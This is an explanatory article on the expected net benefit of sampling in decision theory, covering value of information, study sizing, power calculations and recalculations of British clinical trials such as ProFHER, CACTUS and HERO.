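# Expected net benefit of sampling: deciding whether research is worth its cost

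## What the expected net benefit of sampling measures

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is a quantity from decision theory that helps people judge whether a study is worth paying for. It applies when someone must choose between options, is unsure which is best, and could run a study before choosing. A study's ENBS is the amount by which its results should improve the choice, on average, minus what the study costs. The best course is to run the feasible study with the highest ENBS, or to act now if none has a positive ENBS.

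"Sampling" here covers any collection of data, from running a clinical trial to trying out a new employee for a week. Older texts call the expected net benefit of sampling the "expected net gain of sampling" (ENGS).

### When information has value

The calculation starts from a list of options, a payoff for each option in each possible state of the world, and a probability for each state. The decision-maker's probabilities before the study are the prior distribution. The decision-maker then uses the study's results to update the prior to a posterior distribution with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Both before and after the study, the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each state.

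Lecture slides from Linköping University, *Meeting 11*, describe someone deciding whether to sell ice cream on a beach tomorrow. Selling earns 50 if at least 30% of visitors buy and loses 200 otherwise. Staying at home earns nothing. The seller knows nothing about demand and treats every proportion from zero to 100% as equally likely, so the chance that at least 30% buy is 0.7. The expected payoff of selling is 50 × 0.7 − 200 × 0.3 = −25, so the seller should stay at home.

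Suppose the seller learns that 6 of 10 visitors bought ice cream today. The chance of a good day rises to about 0.98 and the expected payoff of selling rises to 44.5, so the seller decides to sell instead of staying at home, and the news is worth 44.5. If only 4 of the 10 had bought, the chance of a good day would still have risen, to 0.79, and the expected payoff of selling would have gone from −25 to −2.5. Despite this large change in belief, the news would have been worth nothing, because the seller would have stayed at home either way.

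Information has value only if some possible result would change the choice. A study can make an estimate much more precise and still be useless for the decision if every plausible result favors the option the decision-maker would have chosen anyway.

Nobody knows the result of a study in advance, so its value has to be an average over the results it might produce. Write V(a, θ) for the payoff of option a when the true state is θ, and y for a result. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected improvement in the decision from seeing the results of a study of a given design and size:

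EVSI = average over y of { highest over a of E[V(a, θ) given y] } − highest over a of E[V(a, θ)]

The last term is what the decision-maker can expect by choosing now. In the first term the result arrives, the decision-maker picks the best option in its light, and the formula averages over all the results that could arrive. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) has the same shape, with the truth itself in place of a study's result:

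EVPI = average over θ of { highest over a of V(a, θ) } − highest over a of E[V(a, θ)]

And the quantity that gives the rule its name is

ENBS = EVSI − cost of the study

EVSI cannot fall below zero, because a decision-maker can ignore a result, and it cannot exceed EVPI, because no study can provide more than perfect information. ENBS subtracts the study's cost from EVSI, so it can be negative and often is. The subtraction makes sense only if the payoffs and the cost are in the same unit, which is easy to arrange in business but takes some work in other fields.

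### A worked example: hiring a salesperson

*Meeting 12*, the next set of slides from the same course, works through a complete example. A firm is deciding whether to hire a car salesperson, who may turn out to be great, good or poor. Not hiring has a payoff of zero. The firm can also take the person on for a one-week trial, at a cost of 40, and count the cars sold. Sales in the week follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average that depends on the person's ability.

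| Salesperson | Prior probability | Payoff if hired | Average sales in the week | Chance of no sale | Posterior probability after no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.10 | 60,000 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Good | 0.50 | 15,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Poor | 0.40 | −30,000 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Given what the firm knows now, the expected payoff of hiring is 60,000 × 0.10 + 15,000 × 0.50 − 30,000 × 0.40 = 1,500. This is above zero, so if the firm had to choose today, it would hire.

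EVPI is the most the firm would pay to know how good the person is before deciding whether to hire. If the person is great or good, the firm would hire anyway, so the knowledge would be worth nothing. If the person is poor, the firm would avoid a loss of 30,000. The probability of that is 0.40, so EVPI is 0.40 × 30,000 = 12,000. This is also the expected loss the firm accepts by hiring under its present uncertainty.

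The trial week gives much weaker information, because a good salesperson can have a bad week and a poor one can get lucky. After a single sale, hiring still has an expected payoff of about 2,200, and more sales strengthen the case for hiring. The firm was going to hire anyway, so in these cases it gains nothing from the trial. Only a week with no sales changes the decision. The probability that the person is poor then rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and the expected payoff of hiring falls to about −8,424. The firm avoids this expected loss by not hiring.

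The chance of a week without a sale, across all three kinds of salesperson, is about 0.44. So EVSI is 0.44 × 8,424, or about 3,707. Subtracting the trial's cost of 40 leaves an ENGS of about 3,667, so the firm should run the trial.

Turning away everyone who sells nothing spares the firm an expected loss of about 7,278 on poor salespeople, but it also gives up about 2,759 in expected profit from good ones who had a bad week and 812 from great ones. Subtracting those lost profits from the avoided loss gives the EVSI of 3,707, so EVSI already includes the effect of the trial's errors.

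The result is also an expectation, not a forecast of what this trial will do. There is a 0.56 probability that the person sells at least one car, in which case the firm hires as planned and has spent 40 on the trial for no gain. A study that only confirms an existing plan may still have been worth paying for.

These figures depend on the prior. Suppose the firm had started out more hopeful, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Hiring would then have an expected payoff of 15,000 and would remain the better choice even after a week with no sale, so no result could change the decision. At the same price, the trial would have an EVSI of zero and an ENBS of −40, though EVPI would still be 3,000.

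The example also measures everything in money, which assumes that a loss of 30,000 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 15,000. If the larger loss would ruin a firm, the firm should use utilities instead of amounts of money.

### Perfect information as a first screen

EVPI is usually far easier to calculate than EVSI because it doesn't require a model of what a study might find, so it is a useful first check. If even perfect information would be worth less than a study costs, the study cannot be worth doing, and there is no need to calculate its EVSI.

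A systematic review of published analyses, *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016), describes an EVPI above the cost of research as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for more research. The hopeful firm above is an extreme case. Its trial cost 40, far less than the EVPI of 3,000, and was still a waste of money.

Both sets of Linköping slides use a less contrived example. A shop can stock 100 units of a product, 50, or none, and does not know whether 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of its customers will buy. Under the shop's prior, stocking 50 is best, with an expected payoff of 7.8, and EVPI is 3.8. The shop can observe customers before it decides, at 0.50 each. Observing ten would cost 5.00, which is more than the EVPI, so the screen rules that study out. Observing five would cost 2.50 and pass the screen, but *Meeting 12* shows that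 the EVSI is only 1.62, which leaves an ENGS of −0.88. Observing a single customer is still worthwhile, with an ENGS of about 0.33, because one purchase is enough to make stocking 100 the better choice. A negative ENBS is therefore a reason to reject only the study it was calculated for, unless EVPI is below the cost of every feasible study, in which case none is worth doing.

### From business decisions to health care

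The method began at Harvard Business School, which had asked Robert Schlaifer, a classical historian, to take over its statistics course. Schlaifer read the standard works on statistics and decided that they missed a businessman's main problem, how to make decisions under uncertainty, as the mathematician Howard Raiffa recalled in an interview with Stephen Fienberg, *The Early Statistical Years* (2008). Raiffa and Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. Its first printing sold perhaps three hundred copies, but it was the first book to set out the value of information in detail, according to Jackson, Presanis and colleagues in *Value of Information* (2017).

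Raiffa and Schlaifer drew the problem as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker picks a study, or the "null experiment" of acting at once. Chance then produces a result, the decision-maker picks an option, and chance reveals the true state. The probabilities for the two chance moves depend on a prior that may be based only on someone's judgement.

Many statisticians of the time would not accept that. Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia University thought it brought opinion into science. In *Decision Analysis* (2002), Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage's reply that it is better to build on shifting sands than on a void. This is a fair defence of using judgement where there is nothing else, but it does not show that the judgements are any good. Raiffa found that engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford gave their probabilities willingly, but the ranges that should have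 contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time. In a choice between two options, such overconfidence tends to make ENBS understate what a study is worth, because a prior that is too narrow makes a change of mind look less likely than it is.

Engineers took up the approach in fields such as hydrology and radiation safety. *Investing in new technology* (2003) still described it as a recent suggestion for medical research, although Raiffa had worked with physicians on decision analysis in the mid-1960s. When a health service has a fixed budget, money spent on the wrong treatment could have improved someone else's health, as Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020) explain in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, the introductory report of a task force of health economists. Uncertainty therefore leads to worse health, and the approach appeals in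 health care because analysts can use it to estimate the value of reducing that uncertainty.

The difficulty is the unit. A car dealer's payoffs are in money already, while a patient's are not. Health economists measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and convert them to money at the rate the decision-maker is willing to pay for each. The net benefit of a treatment is then

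net benefit = QALYs × willingness to pay per QALY − cost

and the incremental net benefit is the net benefit of one treatment minus that of another. In a choice between two treatments, a study has value only if its results could push the expected incremental net benefit across zero.

The rate can decide which treatment looks better today, and therefore which results would be a reason to switch. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of about £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. If a treatment adds 0.1 QALY per patient and costs £2,500 more than the current one, its incremental net benefit is −£500 at £20,000 per QALY and +£500 at £30,000.

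Some research aims to estimate a quantity rather than to inform a choice between named options. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues wanted to know which new data would most improve estimates of how many people in Britain have HIV. They treated the choice of which number to report as the decision, and the expected squared error of that number as the loss. Almost any result changes the reported number a little, so almost any data have some value. The journal version of *Value of Information* points out that calculating an ENBS then requires putting a monetary value on a given gain in precision. That value is harder to defend than a price per QALY, because it depends on what people will later do with the estimate.

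To decide whether a study is worth running, analysts multiply its EVSI per patient by the size of the beneficiary population and compare the total with the study's cost. The beneficiary population is everyone who has the condition while the results stay relevant. Suppose a trial has an EVSI of £4 per patient, the condition affects 50,000 new patients a year, and the results will stay relevant for five years. The EVSI for the whole population is then £1 million, so a trial costing £1.5 million is not worth running. If the results stay relevant for ten years, the total doubles to £2 million, ignoring any discount for later benefits, and the trial is worth running. Nobody knows in advance when a better treatment will arrive, and Jackson and colleagues advise analysts to test how far their conclusions depend on the size of this population.

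The other adjustment is to the cost, which covers more than the research budget. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024) separates fixed costs, such as writing the protocol and setting up sites, from those that grow with the number of patients and the length of follow-up. It then adds the health that patients lose if a health service withholds a treatment until the study is finished. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) includes this loss in the formula by counting what the whole population gains from the treatments it receives while the trial is running. A cheap trial can therefore have a negative ENBS if it takes years to report and most patients receive the worse treatment in the meantime.

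## What theory says about the size of a study

A larger study gives a more reliable answer but costs more. If a study compares two treatments and the prior is a normal distribution (the bell curve), a short formula gives the EVSI for every study size. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with first writing down the formula and applies it to experiments at Netflix.

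### The formula for two treatments

Suppose the incremental net benefit of a new treatment over the current one has a prior with mean m and standard deviation s0. A trial gives each treatment to n patients. If net benefit varies from patient to patient with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two groups' averages has a sampling variance of v = 2σ²/n.

After the trial, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior mean somewhere between m and the trial's result:

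posterior mean = (v × m + s0² × result) / (v + s0²)

Nobody knows this number before the trial, but the decision-maker can work out its distribution. It is normal, and its average is m, because if the decision-maker expected the trial to move the estimate up, the estimate should already be higher. Its standard deviation is

s = s0² / √(s0² + v)

In a very small trial, v is very large and s is close to zero, so the posterior mean will stay near m. As the trial becomes very large, s approaches s0 and the posterior mean approaches the true value.

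The decision-maker will use the new treatment if the posterior mean is above zero and the current one otherwise. Compared with always using the current treatment, the payoff is the posterior mean when that is positive and zero when it is not. Averaging this payoff over the normal distribution, and subtracting what the decision-maker would expect by choosing now, gives

EVSI per patient = s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |m| / s

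Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under it to the left of −z. That area is also the chance that the trial will reverse the choice. With N future patients,

ENBS = N × EVSI per patient − fixed cost − 2n × cost per participant

In an invented case, a new treatment looks better by £500 per patient, with a prior standard deviation of £1,000. Net benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of £10,000. The decision will affect 20,000 future patients, and a trial costs £500,000 to set up plus £2,000 per participant.

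| Patients per arm | Chance of reversing the choice | EVSI per patient | EVSI for 20,000 patients | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | £0.82 | £0.02m | £0.54m | −£0.52m |
| 50 | 13% | £30 | £0.59m | £0.70m | −£0.11m |
| 100 | 19% | £62 | £1.23m | £0.90m | £0.33m |
| 250 | 25% | £112 | £2.24m | £1.50m | £0.74m |
| 400 | 27% | £135 | £2.70m | £2.10m | £0.60m |
| 1,570 | 30% | £177 | £3.55m | £6.78m | −£3.23m |

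ENBS is positive from about 60 to about 645 patients per arm and peaks at about 261. The peak is fairly flat, and any size between 200 and 350 per arm gives an ENBS within £70,000 of the maximum. A somewhat wrong size therefore loses little, provided the prior and the population are about right.

The number of future patients matters much more. With 5,000 instead of 20,000, a trial of any size would cost more than it is worth. The trial starts to be worth its cost at about 13,000 future patients.

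ENBS can settle other design questions besides size. In *Dimensions of Design Space*, Conti and Claxton (2008) used it to choose how many patients to put in each arm of a trial of zanamivir, a flu drug, and whether to add a survey of quality of life or a study of how the disease progresses. They point out that equal arms are seldom best because the arms seldom cost the same. An analyst also has to evaluate each combination of studies as a whole, because its value is not the sum of the studies' separate values.

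### Why the first few observations may be worth nothing

The trial with ten patients per arm would cost £40,000 for participants, plus the fixed cost, but its information is worth only about £16,000. Its results would reverse the choice of treatment only if they showed the new treatment doing at least £10,000 per patient worse than the current one. With 250 patients per arm, a shortfall of £400 would be enough.

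EVSI then grows quickly before slowing. Going from 10 to 20 patients per arm multiplies it by more than seven, while going from 200 to 400 adds only about a third. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the sample size beyond which each extra patient adds less value than the one before. In this example, that size is about 35 per arm.

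Because of this shape, a search that adds one pair of patients at a time can miss the best size. Up to about eight patients per arm, each additional pair adds less than the £4,000 it costs, so someone who stops at the first unprofitable pair would enrol no one. The usual test for an optimum, that the last pair is worth exactly what it costs, holds at two sizes here, about 8 and about 261 per arm. The smaller is a low point of ENBS, and Azevedo and colleagues prove that the larger is optimal, provided some size is worth its cost.

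The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that the first small piece of information can be worthless in a wide range of decisions. If one option is clearly ahead, evidence too weak to put another in front won't change the decision. According to the abstract of *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, information that is worthless at first but eventually useful must have rising returns somewhere in between.

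There are exceptions, such as when the two treatments look equally good (m = 0). Even weak evidence would then be enough to choose between them, and in the example ten patients per arm would be worth £87 per future patient instead of 82 pence.

Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. If a decision-maker can always get information in its most useful form, the marginal return to more information never rises, partly because one can choose between experiments at random. A one-in-twenty chance of running the trial with 261 patients per arm has an expected EVSI of about £114,000, while a certain trial with 13 per arm has an EVSI of about £39,000, for the same expected number of participants. Funders don't usually decide by lottery whether to run a trial, but they can get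 a similar effect by paying for one adequate trial instead of twenty tiny ones.

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* applies the same logic to a choice among many options that look alike, where it is often better to ignore some than to test all of them a little. But this advice depends on the prior. A normal prior makes very large effects extremely rare, whereas Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, found that they were much more common among experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Under a prior that allows for this, it is better to run many small tests, because an exceptionally good idea will stand out even in a small one.

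### When information can do harm

A study's EVSI cannot be negative, however small the study is. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof, which he credits to the statistician I. J. Good. Any option's current expected payoff equals the average of its expected payoffs after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. Someone who waits for the result can pick the best option for each one, and on average this cannot do worse than choosing the same option whatever the result. Skyrms found that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s.

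The proof assumes that the study does not alter the thing it measures. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best option, and knows this in advance. Finally, it assumes a single prior. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for people whose probabilities are ranges instead of numbers, under the plausible theories of how such people should choose.

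The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that whoever acts on the results shares the values and prior used in the calculation and is free to ignore a weak result. Suppose that in the example doctors would use the new treatment if there were no trial, but once a trial has started they will use it only if the result is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equal. A trial with 50 patients per arm would then be worth −£413 per future patient, because it would usually fail to reach significance even if the new treatment were better, and doctors would abandon a treatment that was still probably the best. The value rises to −£220 with 250 patients per arm and to about £82 with 1,570. Even that is less than half of what the same data would be worth to someone who used them well.

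An analyst who knows how others will react can include their reactions in the calculation. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, work out the best sample size when one party designs a study and another, with the same goals but a different prior, analyzes it.

### Delay, uptake and viewpoint

The table assumes that results arrive at once. Early calculations for medical trials made the same assumption, and excluded only the trial's own participants from the population that would benefit. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, pointed out that patients treated elsewhere during recruitment, follow-up and analysis also miss the benefit. Accounting for these patients lowers both EVSI and ENBS, so fewer trials are worthwhile and the worthwhile ones are smaller.

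Suppose the 20,000 patients in the example arrive over ten years and a trial with 250 per arm takes two years. Only 16,000 patients are left to benefit from the result, so EVSI falls to £1.79 million. If the health service withholds the new treatment during the trial, 3,750 patients miss out on an expected £500 each, and ENBS falls from £0.74 million to −£1.59 million. If the service adopts the treatment at once and runs the trial alongside, only the 250 patients in the control arm miss out, and ENBS is £0.16 million. Adopting first is better on these figures, as long as doctors will still randomize patients and the service can drop the treatment cheaply if the trial shows it isn't worthwhile.

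In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Andrew Willan (2014) shows how much such assumptions can change an answer. Willan considers whether to repeat a Canadian trial called CADET-Hp, which had added two antibiotics to the standard drug for indigestion. Symptoms cleared up in 51% of the patients who received antibiotics and 37% of the others, and the antibiotics also appeared to save money. Valuing each success at $250, Willan estimated an 88% chance that the antibiotics were cost-effective.

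The best new trial had 463 patients per arm and an ENBS of $1.3 million, assuming 80,000 new patients a year for 20 years, all available for the trial, and instant results. When Willan assumed instead that the trial could recruit only 1% of patients and that results would take 15 months after the last one joined, the best size fell to zero. Withholding the antibiotics for those 15 months alone would cost $8.7 million, while even perfect information was worth only about $6.6 million.

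The third version drops the assumption that doctors follow the evidence. Willan supposed that no doctors would prescribe the antibiotics if the chance that they were cost-effective was 75% or less, that all doctors would if it was 99% or more, and that use would rise steadily in between. Only 31% of patients would then receive them on the existing evidence. The best trial in this version had 486 patients per arm and an ENBS of $64.3 million, nearly ten times the value of perfect information in the first version.

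That value must come mostly from persuading doctors to prescribe a treatment that already looked better, since the trial was expected to raise its use to 70%, rather than from finding out which treatment is better. A training program might persuade doctors for less money, and Willan and Eckermann (2010), in *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation*, propose a way to value such programs too. A trial is also worth less if doctors ignore its result. Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, notes that the usual assumption of immediate and complete uptake can make ENBS too high or too low. Her method simulates the trial's possible results and gives each treatment a market share that depends on how strongly the result supports it.

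The best study size also depends on which patients the funder counts. In the example, four provinces with 5,000 patients each would all refuse to fund a trial that is well worth running for the four together. Willan expects funders that act for small jurisdictions to find that the best size is zero more often than national funders do.

In *Optimal sample size determinations from an industry perspective* (2008), Willan bases the value of a trial on the company's profit. Data are valuable to the company because they raise the probability that a regulator approves the drug. The best sample size depends on profit per patient and market share as well as on how many people have the disease. Health matters only so far as it affects approval and sales, so the best size for the company can differ from the best size for society, even if both have the same prior. The basic model assumes that profit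 per patient and market share do not depend on the trial's results, although an extension lets market share depend on the size of the effect.

### The dispute over power calculations

Most trials get their size from a power calculation. The designers choose the smallest difference that would matter, usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (a type I error), and accept a 10% or 20% chance of missing a difference of the chosen size (a type II error). In the example, a difference of £1,000 and error rates of 5% and 20% give about 1,570 patients per arm. The trial would cost £6.78 million, more than the £3.96 million that perfect information would be worth.

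Willan and Pinto (2005), in *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design*, object that these error rates are much the same in every trial, whatever the consequences of an error. Willan compares two trials. One tested two colors of laser light for an eye disease, and choosing between them only required turning a dial. The other compared caesarean section with vaginal delivery for breech babies. Wrongly declaring one color better does almost no harm, while wrongly recommending surgery does a great deal, yet the conventional approach allows a 5% chance of either error. He adds that designers often start with the number of patients they can afford and then find the "important difference" that justifies it.

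The conventional calculation also leaves out how many people the decision will affect. In the example, it gives 1,570 patients per arm whether there are 5,000 future patients or two million. That size is best for about 340,000 future patients. For two million, the best trial has about 4,000 per arm, so a power calculation can make a trial too small as well as too large.

Businesses have less reason than regulators to fear type I errors. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) studied marketing tests in which a firm tries two versions of an advertisement on some customers and sends the winner to the rest. If the two versions work equally well and switching between them costs nothing, wrongly declaring a winner loses no money. The most profitable test is usually much smaller than one sized by a power calculation, and its size grows no faster than the square root of the number of customers.

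The best reply to these arguments is that a trial often has more than one user. ENBS is calculated for a decision-maker who believes the prior, but a regulator has no reason to believe a prior supplied by the company that wants its drug approved. Limits on error rates also discourage companies from testing bad drugs. Suppose approval is worth £200 million to a company and a trial costs £20 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the company can expect only £5 million from testing it and will not run the trial. If the regulator instead started from an even-handed prior and approved any drug that looked better than the alternative, the chance would be 50% and testing useless drugs would be very profitable. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) cites several recent papers on how to design statistical rules when self-interested people decide whether to run a trial.

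A trial with 250 patients per arm estimates the difference to within about £1,750, with 95% confidence. This is enough for someone who already has the prior in the example and only needs to know whether to change their decision. A doctor with a different prior, or a researcher who wants to know the size of the effect, would learn much less from the trial.

One response is to estimate the prior from data, as *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) does with the results of earlier studies of related treatments. This leaves less room for opinion. Sudijono and colleagues note that technology firms have records of many past experiments and want to improve a known measure, so the case for ENBS is strongest there. For a new kind of drug, there may be no earlier studies to use.

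Another approach, the minimax regret rule, does without a prior. It picks the design with the smallest worst-case expected loss compared with knowing the truth. Azevedo and colleagues compare the three approaches for a firm with 1,000 branches considering an innovation that it expects to lower revenue by 5%, give or take 5 points. When testing in every branch would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110 branches and gains 0.16% of revenue. Minimax regret uses 187 branches and gains 0.11%, while a power calculation uses 890 and loses about 0.5%. When testing costs a tenth as much, the power calculation does almost as well as the others.

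Controlled error rates and ENBS can be used together. A regulator can keep its 5% rule while the funder uses ENBS to choose the size, but the funder then has to include the rule in the calculation. In the original example, with no delay, if doctors keep using the current treatment unless a trial finds a significant advantage for the new one, the best size is about 800 patients per arm. That is three times the size the simple formula recommends and half the size the power calculation recommends.

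## What recalculated and simulated trials show

The formula for two treatments works when the prior is normal and the trial measures net benefit directly. Many models of health decisions are more complicated. They may follow patients through the stages of a disease for decades, while a trial provides data on only a few of the quantities involved. Analysts then have to estimate EVSI by simulation.

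### Simulating a study before running it

The computer draws one set of parameter values from the prior, takes them as the true values, and simulates the data that the proposed study would produce. It then updates the prior with those data, calculates each option's expected net benefit, and records the highest. It repeats this for thousands of simulated studies. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average of the recorded values minus the highest expected net benefit available without the study.

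In the invented example, the trial has 250 patients per arm, and before the trial the new treatment looks better by £500 per patient. The computer might draw a true difference of −£300 and then, because samples are noisy, a trial result of −£1,000. The posterior mean would be −£333, so the decision-maker would keep the current treatment and the computer would record zero. Over many draws, the recorded values average about £612, £112 more than the £500 expected without a trial.

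In that example, one line of arithmetic gives the posterior mean. In a complicated model, the computer has to draw new sets of parameter values from the posterior for every imaginary study and run the whole model on each set. This is called nested simulation. With 5,000 studies and 5,000 draws for each, valuing a single study size takes 25 million model runs.

Regression avoids most of this work. For each imaginary study, the computer already has a summary of the data, such as the number of deaths, and the net benefit under the parameter values that generated the data. An analyst can plot net benefit against the summary and fit a smooth curve. The curve's height at a given summary is the average net benefit across studies with similar results, which is approximately the posterior mean. The model therefore has to run only once per imaginary study, but the summary must capture everything in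 the data that would affect the decision.

Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, tested regression and three other shortcuts on three health economic models. All four gave answers similar to those from nested simulation, in minutes or hours instead of weeks. Vervaart, Strong and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, found an even larger difference in speed when they valued longer follow-up in a cancer-style trial. Nested simulation took 80 hours and regression took 37 seconds. Their estimates for one extra year of follow-up were 7.50 and 7.52 months of life per patient.

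Estimates from faster methods still contain random error. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* (Flight, Julious and colleagues, 2021) used data from CACTUS, a pilot trial of computer-based speech therapy for people who had lost language after a stroke. It compared five designs for a full trial, four of which could stop early on clinical results, and found an ENBS of £4.8 million to £5.5 million. But the standard error of each EVSI was more than £5 per patient, or about £1.4 million across the 276,000 people who might benefit, which is twice the difference in ENBS between the best and worst designs. The simulation gives good grounds for running a trial, which would cost about £2.1 million, but it cannot show which of the five designs is best.

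### Three British trials, recalculated

Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, brought together recalculations of three completed trials. ProFHER tested surgery against a sling for fractures at the top of the upper arm. Big CACTUS was the full trial of the speech therapy, and HERO compared hydroxychloroquine with a placebo for arthritis of the hand.

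Each trial's original design was compared with the fixed sample size that had the highest ENBS and with a design that stops recruiting once another pair of patients (one in each arm) is not expected to be worth its cost.

| Trial | Design | Pairs of patients | Cost of trial | Total expected net benefit | Gain over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | Original | 125 | £1.47m | £51.2m | – |
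| ProFHER | Best fixed size | 112 | £1.42m | £51.2m | under £0.01m |
| ProFHER | Can stop early | 73 on average | £1.25m | £51.2m | £0.14m |
| CACTUS | Original | 95 | £1.22m | £102m | – |
| CACTUS | Best fixed size | 435 | £2.82m | £107.3m | £5.3m |
| CACTUS | Can stop early | 166 on average | £2.66m | £108.8m | £6.8m |
| HERO | Original | 124 | £0.84m | £52.0m | – |
| HERO | Best fixed size | 177 | £0.92m | £52.04m | £0.04m |
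| HERO | Can stop early | 174 on average | £0.92m | £52.14m | £0.1m |

The design that could stop early raised the total by 6.7% in CACTUS and by less than 0.3% in the other two trials. These percentages are hard to interpret because the total includes everything future patients are expected to gain from a better choice of treatment. Most reasonably sized trials would secure the bulk of that gain, so a different design can change the total only slightly.

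Comparing the gains with the trials' costs is more useful. The best fixed size for CACTUS would have cost £1.6 million more than the original and still left patients and the health service £5.3 million better off. In HERO, spending almost £90,000 more would have produced a net gain of about £40,000. Stopping ProFHER early would have saved about £210,000, but the net gain would have been £140,000, which suggests that the smaller trial would have led to slightly worse treatment decisions.

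The CACTUS figures for early stopping are inconsistent. The costs of the two fixed designs imply about £4,700 per extra pair, so a trial with 166 pairs should cost about £1.55 million, not the reported £2.66 million. Flight and colleagues also calculated the £108.8 million total by a different method from the other totals. The evidence therefore supports a larger CACTUS trial more strongly than one that can stop early.

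The gain in HERO is small largely because of the prior. In *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design*, Welch, Forster and colleagues (2024) assumed that neither treatment looked better beforehand and gave the prior only as much weight as two pairs of patients. This implies a standard deviation of about £5,400 per patient, or 0.18 QALYs, which would be a very large effect for one year of a drug for hand pain. With this prior, the normal formula gives the same totals for the two fixed sizes, £52.0 million and £52.04 million, when only the cost of recruiting patients is subtracted. A trial with just ten pairs would have 91% of the value of perfect information under the same prior.

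With a prior standard deviation of £1,000 instead, the best fixed size would be about 370 pairs, which would gain about £0.6 million over the original trial, on a total of about £8 million. HERO's original size looks nearly ideal only because the prior makes large differences so likely that a small trial would usually detect them.

### When the trials could have stopped

The early-stopping design compares the posterior mean with a boundary that analysts calculate before the trial. They work backwards from the largest permitted sample size, so the boundary reflects every later opportunity to stop. Once the posterior mean crosses the boundary, recruitment ends, but researchers still follow up everyone who has already joined.

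In *Cost-effective clinical trial design* (Forster, Brealey and colleagues, 2021), the boundary uses each patient's results after one year. ProFHER recruited about 47 pairs a year, so about 47 pairs would have joined before the first result arrived. Analysing the real data after every ten pairs would have stopped recruitment at 107 pairs, saving about £73,000, or 5% of the budget. The recommendation would still have been to use a sling, because surgery cost about £1,800 more per patient and did not improve health.

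HERO would have run to its full 124 pairs. Its final estimate favored the placebo by only £45 per patient, with a 95% confidence interval from £1,387 in favor of the placebo to £1,296 in favor of the drug. Welch and colleagues point out that timing also limited the possible savings. About 74 pairs would have joined before the first one-year result, leaving room for three analyses before recruitment ended, and only 12 to 15% of the budget could have been saved in that period. If follow-up lasts as long as recruitment, a trial cannot save anything by stopping recruitment early.

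### What a finished trial's data cannot show

A single real trial gives only one stopping point, so Forster and colleagues built 5,000 artificial versions of ProFHER to find out how the design would perform on average. They drew patients at random from the real trial, with replacement, so some patients appeared several times in a version and others not at all. When the maximum was 125 pairs, the trials stopped at between 57 and 125 pairs. The design recommended a sling in 91% of them, compared with 96% when every trial ran to full size.

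If surgery really is worse by £1,800 per patient, as the data suggest, those five extra wrong decisions in every hundred cost an average of £90 per future patient. That would outweigh the £210,000 saving if the decision affected more than about 2,300 people. The stopping rule is designed to do best on average across its prior, which includes much larger differences, so it can do worse than a fixed trial when the true difference is moderate.

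Resampling cannot show whether the original trial was right. If ProFHER happened to recruit people who did unusually badly after surgery, the artificial trials would tend to repeat the error. A high rate of agreement with the original recommendation is therefore weak evidence of how often the design would choose the better treatment.

Reanalysing completed trials cannot recreate the position of someone planning one. The analysts took the variation between patients, the speed of recruitment and the research costs from the completed trials, while planners would have had to guess them. Resampling also adds no new patients, so Welch and colleagues had to use HERO's data twice to see what would happen if it had 248 pairs. They also treated patients from the same clinic as unrelated.

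The comparison also favors the designs based on ENBS because it scores them on what they were built to maximize, and Flight and colleagues say it is no surprise that the original designs deliver less value. Flight and colleagues also assumed that research costs per patient would stay the same, although frequent analyses would probably add to them. A trial that stops early may also not persuade doctors. About 37% of the artificial ProFHER trials stopped at the first opportunity, with less than half the original number of patients, and Forster and colleagues doubt that surgeons would change their practice because of so small a trial.

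A research team could get better evidence by running the stopping rule during a conventional trial without acting on it. The team would have to choose the prior and estimate the costs in advance, and could later compare the rule's recommendation with the full results.

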